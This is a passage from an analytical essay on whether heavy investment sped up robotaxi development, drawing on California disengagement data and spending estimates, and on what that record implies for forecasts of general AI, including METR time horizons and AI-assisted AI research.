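Annual spending before the first driverless ride would be a fairer measure, but the companies that opened services have published too little to compare it. The order in which they opened matches their spending slightly better. Waymo was among the biggest spenders and opened first, in 2020. But it also started four years before Cruise and Baidu, which opened in 2022, and that head start is enough to explain its lead.

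### Did progress quicken after 2016?

Most of the money arrived after 2015. If it sped up the engineering, the cars should have improved faster from about 2016 on. California has the only long public record that might show this. Since 2014 the state has required companies to report disengagements during testing, which are the times when a safety driver takes over or the software hands over control.

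Google's figures improved about fourfold between 2015 and 2016, according to Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017). Waymo (2019) reported a rise from 5,595 miles per disengagement in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018. The other figures in the table come from Claims Journal (2018, 2020); Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021); Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*; The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and its earlier coverage; and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*. Consumer Watchdog campaigns against the industry, but its totals come from the state.

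| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise | Zoox | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1,300 | No figure | No figure | Robohub |
| 2016 | 5,128 | No figure | No figure | The Robot Report |
| 2017 | 5,595 | No figure | 160 | Waymo; Claims Journal |
| 2018 | 11,017 | No figure | No figure | Waymo |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | No figure | Claims Journal |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | No figure | Crowe |
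| 2021 | About 7,900 | About 42,000 | About 7,800 | Hawkins |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements reported | 177,602 | The Robot Report |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Programme closed | 60,682 | Consumer Watchdog |

Taken literally, Waymo's figures suggest that its progress slowed when the money came. Its figure increased fourfold in 2016 but only 9% in 2017, when, according to McKinsey, investment in autonomous driving peaked. From 2016 to 2020 it grew 5.8-fold, or about 55% a year, and in 2025 it was still below its 2020 level.

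A more favorable analysis by IDTechEx, a market research firm, found that the top three robotaxi companies more than doubled their miles per disengagement every year from 2015, until growth slowed to 1.5 times between 2020 and 2021. But the top three changed over time, and Waymo dropped out in 2021. Picking each year's best performers makes the trend look steeper than any one company's progress.

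None of these trends is very reliable, because companies have wide discretion over what they report. If a safety driver takes over and a simulation later shows that the car would have driven safely without help, one company may report the event and another may not. Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles for 2017 and none for 2023. Cruise also reported none for 2023, the year it lost its permits after the San Francisco accident.

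Companies also choose which roads they test on. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, said that to look better he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do his real testing elsewhere. Waymo's disengagements rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021, partly because it drove almost four times as far, but the company also blamed its switch to a different vehicle, the Jaguar. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if its software hasn't improved.

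Another fault probably explains much of Waymo's stagnation after 2020. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that companies don't have to report disengagements in driving under a deployment permit, the kind that covers a finished service. Once Waymo's cars could handle a part of the city well enough for the public, Waymo could stop reporting disengagements there while still reporting those in harder new areas. A company could therefore improve every year and still report the same figure.

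The DMV warned against using the reports to compare companies and proposed replacing them with other measures, such as hard braking and cars that get stuck. Those measures would improve the data only from 2026 on, not for earlier years such as 2016.

Driverless miles are a clearer sign of progress, since a company that removes the safety driver is trusting its own software. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco they rose from 70,000 to 13.5 million in two years. But a company can also add miles by buying more cars, so this growth doesn't show how much faster the software improved. The public data are almost no help in judging whether engineering sped up after 2016.

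### How many programmes did the same work?

Waymo accounted for about 22% of the at least $16 billion that 30 companies had spent on fully self-driving cars by early 2020. The other companies had not opened a driverless service by the time Waymo did, and much of their spending went on duplicated work, such as mapping the same cities, developing software to recognise cyclists, and running test fleets to find the same faults.

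Some duplication is useful as insurance. If ten programmes each have an independent 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But most of the actual programmes used lidar and detailed maps, and several had leaders from the same DARPA teams, so a problem that stopped one might well have stopped the others. Tesla's camera-based programme was a more useful hedge than another lidar programme, because it could succeed where the common approach failed.

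Companies duplicated less road testing than their number suggests. Google drove 97% of the autonomous miles reported in California for 2016. Hawkins found that only 22 of the 50 companies registered there in 2021 reported any testing. In 2023, Waymo, Cruise and Zoox drove about 91% of the state's 9.07 million test miles. Most of the other companies can't have found many rare failures on public roads in California, whatever they spent on engineers.

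Funding rivals as insurance also saves time only if the leader fails. Waymo started first and opened first, so no rival had to take its place. Its rivals' spending could have brought the Phoenix opening forward only indirectly, for example by pushing Alphabet to spend more or by helping to create a market for sensors.

### Did later entrants need less time?

If spending on the first programme produced knowledge that others could use, later programmes should have been quicker, and they were slightly quicker. Google, Cruise and Baidu, which started by 2013, took an average of 9.7 years to open a driverless service. Zoox, Pony.ai and WeRide, which started between 2014 and 2017, took an average of 8.7 years.

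That one-year difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count stops at the end of 2025. A company that started in 2017, as WeRide did, could not have a recorded time longer than eight years. WeRide took eight, and any programme from that year that needs 12 is still missing from the average.

Testing data from the early stages suggest that newcomers caught up quickly. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) examined 24 months of California reports. Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles, and Pony.ai reached about 0.2 within five years of its founding. Zoox had 0.6, but it improved from one disengagement every 160 miles in 2017 to about one every 7,800 in 2021. It did not open to the public until four years later. Newcomers seem to have caught up most easily where others had already shown what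 to do.

Evidence from other industries gives this some support. *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* compared about 200 Japanese and American firms and found that the Japanese firms had large advantages in time and cost when they built on outside technology, but apparently none when they used their own. It compared countries rather than pioneers and followers, so it shows only that using outside technology can save time for firms that are good at it. A robotaxi newcomer could hire experienced engineers and buy better lidar and chips than Google could in 2009, so some of the progress that seems to come from the newcomer's own spending comes from starting later.

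### Waiting for other people's inventions

Deep networks for perception, and the graphics chips that ran them, came largely from outside the car programmes. If Google's cars could not have become reliable enough without them, a bigger budget in 2010 would have made little difference until about the middle of the decade. That wait would belong in A, although companies outside the driving business were spending heavily during it.

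But waiting for researchers elsewhere to improve neural networks delayed Google's project only if the rest of the work was finished first. During the wait, Google's team could build maps, design sensors and learn how its cars failed. If that work took until the mid-2010s anyway, the wait caused no delay. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that work took longer than the neural network research.

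Outside advances made after 2020, such as the vision-language models in Waymo's newer software, came too late to affect the first opening in Phoenix, but they may have helped Waymo expand to more cities. Some of these advances were not strictly from outside, because they came from Google, Waymo's sister company. Alphabet could therefore have paid for a useful advance without recording the expense in the car project's accounts.

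### The loop that engineers have to repeat

Much of the serial time in this industry comes from finding and fixing failures one round at a time. A fleet drives until it meets a failure. Engineers find the cause, change the software, and check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. They have to finish this before more driving can reveal the next failure.

Suppose one turn of the loop takes ten weeks: four to find the failure, two to fix it and four to validate the fix. Ten times as many cars would cut the first step to about three days and the whole loop to 6.4 weeks. Forty turns would then take about five years instead of nearly eight. Adding even more cars would save little, because fixing the failure and validating the fix would still take six weeks per turn.

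Money spent on fleets is worth more late in a project than early, at least until validation becomes the slowest step. This is because failures take longer to find as the cars improve. If failures become ten times rarer, the original fleet needs 40 weeks to find one, and the loop stretches to 46 weeks. A fleet ten times as large keeps the loop at ten weeks. Ten times as many cars would also cover RAND's minimum mileage without a death in a tenth of the time.

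Simulation can shorten validation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles, describes how Waymo reran disengagements in simulation to find out whether the car would have hit something if the safety driver had not stepped in. Engineers then don't have to wait for the same danger to recur on a real road. But they still have to write a fix before they can validate it, and when a fix fails, as Waymo's did for school buses and freeway construction zones, they have to repeat both steps.

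A new vehicle is a larger change of the same kind. Moving the sensors changes the data the software receives, and a company can't fully test the effect on the old car. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters in the year it introduced the Jaguar. The figure was still below its old level two years later, although harder test roads may be part of the reason.

Under the rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for a permit to deploy. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) puts the minimum for light vehicles at 50,000 miles in each testing phase. A rich company could cover that distance quickly, since a hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would reach the minimum for one phase in five days. The required sequence and the review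 time are harder to shorten. Robotaxi companies must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026).

Waymo received its four approvals from the California Public Utilities Commission in July 2019, February 2022, November 2022 and August 2023. Waymo was still developing its cars for much of those four years, so they shouldn't all be counted as regulatory delay. Phoenix didn't get a public service until 2020, even though California's rules don't apply there.

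### The case that money helped

Money kept Waymo, the leading programme, running for the 11 years it took to open a service, whereas Uber and Argo gave up within six. The formula T = A + B/s doesn't account for this, because it predicts that a poorly funded company will finish late, when the company may instead go bankrupt. Alphabet's willingness to keep funding Waymo may have mattered more than the budget in any one year.

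Money also probably made lidar cheaper sooner, and it paid for fleets that exposed failures a handful of cars would have taken decades to encounter. Google's rivals may have helped too, if Alphabet spent more because it feared losing to them. Alphabet's spending on the project did rise sharply after those rivals entered, but the cars' progress could also explain the increase.

### The case that haste cost time

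Uber's cars were off public roads for nine months after the death in Tempe, and Cruise never reopened its driverless service after the accident in San Francisco. Cruise had 510 cars in California and drove more driverless test miles there in 2023 than any other company. In 2024, the state's total test mileage fell by half, to 4.5 million, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise's exit could account for up to 58% of that fall.

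Nobody has shown that a later launch would have prevented Cruise's accident or made the company handle it more honestly, so it is unclear whether haste destroyed one of the two leading American programmes.

The boom also did less visible harm by dividing experienced engineers, including several who had left Google's project, among companies that kept their work secret. Investors then lost patience, and Argo closed while its cars were still improving. Dierickx and Cool's argument applies well here, because a team that spends heavily for six years and then disbands leaves much less behind than one that spends half as much a year for twelve. The same billions, spread over fewer programmes and more years, might have produced a second American robotaxi company by now.

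Haste delayed Uber and Cruise, but there is little sign that it delayed the industry's first service, because Waymo did not have to stop after either company's accident.

### How many years did it save?

Waymo's own budget allows a rough estimate of how far the money brought the Phoenix opening forward. Google's project cost about $160 million a year up to 2015. The $3.5 billion estimate for early 2020 implies about $580 million a year after that, or 3.7 times as much. Waymo opened in Phoenix nearly five years after the start of 2016. The table shows when it would have opened on the old budget, depending on how much of the work in those five years extra money could speed up. The last column assumes that the speed of this work rises with the square root of spending, to allow for diminishing returns.

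| Share of the work that money could divide | Opening on the old budget | With diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 2020 |
| Half | 2027 | 2023 |
| All | 2033 | 2025 |

The extremes are implausible because some of the work, such as collecting test miles, can clearly be split up and done in parallel, while some, such as validating a fix, clearly has to wait for earlier steps. The research on development costs also makes the column with diminishing returns more believable than the other. Waymo's extra spending therefore probably brought the first service forward by a few years, and two or three is a better guess than ten. This estimate assumes that Alphabet would have kept funding the work on the old budget. The share of work that can be split up is a judgement, because there are no data on it.

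Other companies had spent at least $12.5 billion by early 2020, but that money probably did much less to bring that date forward. Most of it paid for repeated work or for backups that Waymo turned out not to need, and the indirect benefits are hard to find in any record. The spending might have saved a year by keeping Alphabet interested, or it might have saved no time at all.

Money has mattered more to the spread of robotaxis since 2020. Providing half a million rides a week requires buying thousands of cars. If its budget had stayed at the 2015 level, Waymo could perhaps have run a good service in Phoenix by now, but not in 15 metropolitan areas.

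## What does the case say about forecasts of general AI?

Self-driving cars took years longer than many of the companies building them had promised, and some writers expect the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level. Others think driving is an unusual problem and a poor guide to the rest of AI. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Some mean an AI that could do any job, including physical ones, while others mean one that could do the work people do at a computer.

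### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), made the most direct argument. An AI with human abilities could drive a car, and a self-driving car needs much less than human intelligence. Therefore:

date of AGI ≥ date of human-level driving

Brooks based his date for human-level driving on Chris Urmson, who by then ran Aurora and had said that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Counting from 2019, that is 2049 to 2069. Brooks considered driving a very low bound for AGI, and his own date for AGI at the time was 2300.

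A reader objected that Brooks had misinterpreted Urmson, who had predicted in other interviews that small deployments would come within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that Urmson clearly meant Level 5. The reader's interpretation fits Urmson's words better, because a phase-in is the time cars take to spread after they work. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix the following year.

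The inequality holds despite this objection, but only if the definition of AGI includes driving. A program in a data centre could do the work of lawyers and programmers and still be too slow to steer a car. Many forecasts are about such a program, though Brooks would not call it AGI.

The inequality also sets no minimum gap between the two dates. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, so AGI in Brooks's sense does not exist either. Both could still arrive in 2030, because an AGI that can drive would make Level 5 possible on the same day. The argument works best as a check on whether forecasts are consistent. Anyone who gives AGI in the broad sense a 30% chance by 2033 has to give Level 5 driving at least a 30% chance by then.

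### If AGI is near, where are the robotaxis?

In *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* (December 2023), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum put the argument in terms of probability. The contributor thought that if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, it was unlikely that no company would have achieved Level 5 by 2023, because driving seemed to be one of the easier problems on the way from video games to everything else.

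One commenter replied that 12 years is a long time in AI. In December 2011, nobody had won a major image-labelling contest with a deep neural network, and the transformer would not be invented for years. A new branch of AI could therefore grow from almost nothing to AGI by 2035, whatever the state of self-driving cars in 2023. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that self-driving cars added little information, since anyone familiar with generative AI already knew it was unreliable. He added that most forecasts of AGI arriving soon depend on AI helping to improve AI, and he didn't see why the lack of self-driving cars was a strong reason to think that would fail.

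The argument resumed on the forum about two years later. A sceptic wrote that deep learning had failed to solve driving despite plenty of money and data, so it was unlikely to solve similarly complex problems soon. Someone replied that Tesla's car computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the network no matter how much data Tesla collects. The sceptic answered that Tesla could put $100,000 computers in a few test cars, and that an impressive demonstration would help its share price.

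That answer has some force, because the lack of a demonstration then counts as evidence that bigger networks are not enough. But it holds only if Tesla would train a separate model for cars it couldn't afford to sell. Another reply was that much driving software consisted of specialised modules and hand-written rules, unlike the single large networks behind chatbots. On that view, the slow progress up to 2020 is mostly evidence about older methods.

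### One more AI spring?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) described the missed 2020 dates as part of a cycle that has repeated since the field began. A breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies invest heavily, and the funding disappears when progress stalls. Researchers call the boom an AI spring and the collapse an AI winter. Mitchell finished her doctorate during a winter, in 1990, and was advised not to put "artificial intelligence" on her job applications.

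She quoted a 1984 warning by the AI researcher Drew McDermott that funding might collapse when autonomous vehicles failed to appear, leaving no money for anything connected with AI. An AI winter followed about five years later.

Investment in self-driving cars collapsed again in 2022 as investors withdrew from robotaxis, but they put far more money into language models. This time the collapse did not cause a general AI winter, though one could still come.

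Mitchell blamed overconfidence on four mistakes. People assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. They assume that what is easy for humans is easy for machines. They describe programs with words such as "understand", which exaggerate what the programs do. They also think of intelligence as separate from the body.

The second mistake, and the most relevant to driving, is underestimating how hard it is to program a computer to see and move, because people do both without effort. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This explains why driving took so long, but it weakens the comparison with AGI. If seeing and moving are especially hard to automate, machines might do a good deal of office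 work before they can drive everywhere.

Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved harder than people expected. Conversational companions arrived within about two years, but the two technologies that have to move through the physical world are still limited or missing.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the driving record in a numerical forecast. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less and is deployed on a large scale by 2043. They listed ten necessary steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

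| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI, where driving enters | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
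| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Driving is one of four examples in the first step, alongside walking robots, simulating a tiny worm's nervous system, and radiology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that all four should be far easier than AGI and that researchers had solved none of them despite years of work. They conclude that the field still lacks some fundamental algorithm.

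One reason driving was slower to automate than board games is that computers can't practise it as quickly. AlphaZero could play 44 million games against itself in nine hours, with the computer scoring every result. A driving company needs a fleet and years on the road to collect its experience. This distinction is useful because it draws attention to how easily a computer can practise each job.

They list 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023, and mark 27 as too optimistic and four as undecided. Elon Musk made eight of the 31. They acknowledge that a few of the predictions might count as true if pilot taxi services are enough.

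They chose their four examples because they were unsolved, which makes the record look worse than it is. The same chapter begins with image recognition, the board game Go and protein structures, where neural networks had matched or beaten people at some or all of the task. Their claim that Waymo had not reached human-level performance is also much less convincing now, since the company reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Their claim about cost was stronger, and Waymo still doesn't publish its costs.

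The driving record makes almost no difference to the paper's final estimate, which depends much more on computing costs, robots and factories. If the first step were certain, the estimate would rise only from 0.40% to 0.67%. Making the second step certain as well would raise it to 1.7%.

Multiplying ten chances together almost always gives a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit. They say they avoided the usual error by estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. A critic could still doubt whether they raised the later chances enough, because once AGI existed, people would have strong reasons to build chip factories quickly, and AGI could help design the robots. Their low number is also not a forecast of slow progress in general, since both expected stunning advances by 2043, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

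### Does software share driving's cost of failure?

Andrej Karpathy, who had used self-driving as a case study for AGI in a 2024 essay, told Patel in October 2025 that his years at Tesla had lengthened his forecasts. He thought useful AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were about a decade away. He also thought that failures in serious software, like failures in driving, can do great harm, because a mistake in production code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

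Patel put the human error rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and doubted that a coding agent would have to be that reliable. Karpathy answered that an agent could easily break an important system. They agreed that agents write so much code that they would do the equivalent of seven years' work in much less time.

Patel also objected that driving companies had to spend years on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Putting AI into a new occupation might then resemble taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that someone has to fill. Once its system was tested, Waymo opened in new cities much faster than it had in its first, which suggests that Patel's comparison is at least reasonable for occupations similar to those in which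 AI already works.

Karpathy conceded that software spreads more easily than anything physical. A company that wants another robotaxi has to buy a car, but it can run another copy of a program on a computer it already has. He expected AI software to face other obstacles that self-driving cars have faced, such as law, insurance and public resistance. He also wondered what its equivalents would be of the traffic cones people put on robotaxis' bonnets and the remote workers passengers never see.

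In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected Karpathy's expectation that AI would progress at roughly its past rate. Mowshowitz thought it "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble the previous decade, given the growing investment and the help researchers already get from AI.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding agents. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still advised programmers to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made subtle conceptual errors. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in February 2026 he said agents had barely worked before December but had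 since become reliable, though they still needed human direction and judgement.

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training new models (Buntz (2026), in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). He therefore had a stake in the industry's success when he made his later remarks, though his reversal came before he joined.

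By October 2026, he saw progress as very uneven. BusinessToday's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that a few specialists can do years of expert work in weeks, while most professionals see "only a modest uplift". He had been wrong about how soon agents would be useful to him, but his expectation of a slow spread has held up better.

### Work that can be checked

Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis, drew a milder lesson. He had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and he expects the same gap throughout machine learning. But he thinks driving could easily be as hard for a computer as science or engineering, because evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly. He also considers driving unusually dependent on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver's main job is to avoid a mistake in the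 rare hard ones.

Engineers can test their work and correct it before anyone relies on it. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly 80% of the time, and tests catch 95% of its failures. The agent tries again whenever the tests fail. On each attempt, it has an 80% chance of delivering correct work and a 1% chance of delivering a mistake that the tests missed, so the share of accepted work that is wrong is:

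0.01 ÷ (0.80 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2%

Checking an agent's work and retrying the failures cuts the error rate from 20% to about 1%, without any improvement in the agent. A self-driving car can't use this method to undo a collision with a pedestrian. However, if the tests catch only half the failures, 11% of the accepted work is wrong. Ordinary tests are most likely to miss the subtle conceptual errors that Karpathy described, so his argument and Christiano's can both be right, about different kinds of software.

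Christiano also notes that insiders in the two fields disagreed with his forecasts in opposite directions. The self-driving engineers he asked had thought his odds on robotaxis were far too high. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that AI would have the economic impact of cheap simulations of human experts by July 2033, and the AGI researchers he most respected thought that was too low.

People often join AGI companies because they expect AGI soon, which makes their confidence less informative. The same selection should have made self-driving engineers confident too, but those in Christiano's small sample evidently weren't. However, Christiano chose the AGI researchers himself, and some insiders in the car industry, such as Urmson, were optimistic in public.

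### How reliable are AI agents now?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and how often an AI completes them. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

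Horizons are much shorter when the AI has to succeed more often. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at only about 15 minutes at 80% reliability. This stricter measure is also rising quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

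Nobody has published horizons at the reliability that driving needs, but a simple model gives an idea of them. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and H is its 50% horizon, the longest task it can complete with reliability q is:

t = H × ln(q) ÷ ln(0.5)

| Required reliability | Longest task if H is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
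| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

The model probably overestimates the agents' reliability, since it predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, while METR measured about 15 minutes. It still shows how an agent can be impressive on a day-long task but unfit to work unsupervised where one failure in a thousand is too many.

It also allows a rough test of Karpathy's comparison. With a 16-hour horizon, the agent fails on average once every 23 hours of work. Patel's figure for human drivers is one mistake every seven years, or 14,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. To match that, the agent would have to become about 600 times as reliable, which takes a little over nine doublings, or about three years at one doubling every four months. This extrapolates from tidy software tasks, and the trend may not last. If it does, automating even software work that requires a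 driver's reliability would take less time than automating driving did.

Mowshowitz notes that Karpathy dislikes METR's graph, and evidence from ordinary use is less dramatic than the graph. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). In a study reported by Ars Technica and cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), human review "absorbed" the gains from coding agents. Karpathy described the same limit in October, saying that mathematicians might be poring over 722 AI-written manuscripts for a while.

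A coding agent whose work a person has to check is closer to a Level 2 car than to a robotaxi. Driver assistance reached ordinary customers years before anyone could take a driverless ride, so the rapid spread of coding agents is weak evidence that companies will soon be able to remove the reviewers. It does show that unfinished AI can be useful in software, which lets companies earn money from it while they improve it.

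### Spending, and AI that works on AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is roughly 21 times the $34 billion minimum spent developing self-driving cars since 2009, and about three times McKinsey's broadest count of investment since 2010.

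The comparison exaggerates the difference in research effort, because most capital spending pays for data centres and equipment used both to serve existing customers and to train new models. More money also can't speed up steps that must happen in sequence. But AI companies have large revenues before reaching AGI, whereas a robotaxi company earns almost nothing until its cars can drive without a human driver. Several driving programmes closed because their owners stopped funding them, and revenue from customers makes that less likely for AI. The risk remains, since AI Forecast Ledger also relays a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

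AI can also work on its own improvement, and driving has no close equivalent. A better robotaxi collects more data, but it doesn't write the next version of its software. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as giving at least a 60% chance that AI will do AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. In October, Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, wrote that the world was in "the early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress begins to run away. He acknowledges his obvious interest in the subject.

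Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make that assessment. If the figure measured working time, and Claude did its share instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long and so go about 1.35 times as fast. That is a real gain, but far from a runaway process. Under the same assumptions, the work would go twice as fast if Claude's share reached 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%.

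The quality of such research is also in doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that engineering is easier to automate than deciding what counts as a good answer. In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, Karpathy described AI as one more in a long line of tools, including code editors and search engines, that help people build better computers.

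### What can one case do?

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to set a prior, the probability they start from before looking at the details. Someone forecasting how late a new railway will open, for example, might start with the delays of earlier railways. Self-driving cars count as only one case, because the 31 predictions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected were about the same technology, and most of the later ones failed for the same reasons.

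A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how little one case can establish. If a forecaster starts with no idea how often ambitious AI projects are late, and s of n known projects were late, the chance that the next one is late is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next project will be late is 1/2 with no earlier cases and 2/3 after one late project. Adding one project that came early brings it back to 1/2. Go is one example. A reader of Brooks's post pointed out that in 2014 experts had expected a program to need at least ten more years to beat the best humans at the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016.

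Radiology would count as a case where the forecast was too optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. Seven years later, there was a shortage of radiologists. Whether AI forecasts seem too optimistic or too pessimistic overall depends heavily on which cases a forecaster includes. Christiano, who made AI predictions on many subjects, thought he had overestimated progress about as often as he had underestimated it.

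### A worked update

Bayes's rule can estimate how much the record of self-driving cars should change a forecast of general AI. Let H be the claim that by the end of 2035 an AI will be able to do nearly all the work people do at a computer. Let E be the slow progress of robotaxis, with no service reaching ten American metropolitan areas before 2026. Suppose someone gives H a 40% chance before considering E.

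They then need two judgements. If H is true, learning methods are powerful, so robotaxis should probably have come a little sooner. But driving has its own difficulties, so E might still have a 50% chance. If H is false, E might have a 70% chance. The updated probability is:

P(H given E) = (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.20 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 32%

The likelihoods are guesses, and people who disagree about driving would choose different ones.

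| View of driving | Chance of E if H is true | Chance of E if H is false | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs mostly different abilities from computer work | 65% | 70% | 38% |
| The two overlap | 50% | 70% | 32% |
| It is a much easier step on the same path | 20% | 70% | 16% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. The last row is close to the sceptic's position on the Effective Altruism Forum, and it was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. Since then, AI agents have become useful programmers while self-driving cars still can't drive everywhere, which suggests that AI doesn't have to master driving before it can do useful computer work.

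A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Christiano had already taken his experience with self-driving cars into account when he arrived at 30%, so applying the update to that figure would be a mistake. Someone who has studied how well AI agents perform should make a smaller update too, because an analogy adds less when they already have direct evidence.

The driving record alone would lower the probability of such an AI by 2035 from 40% to 1% only if robotaxi deployment this slow had about a 1% chance of happening in a world on course for that AI. This assumes the chance stays at 70% in a world not on course for it.
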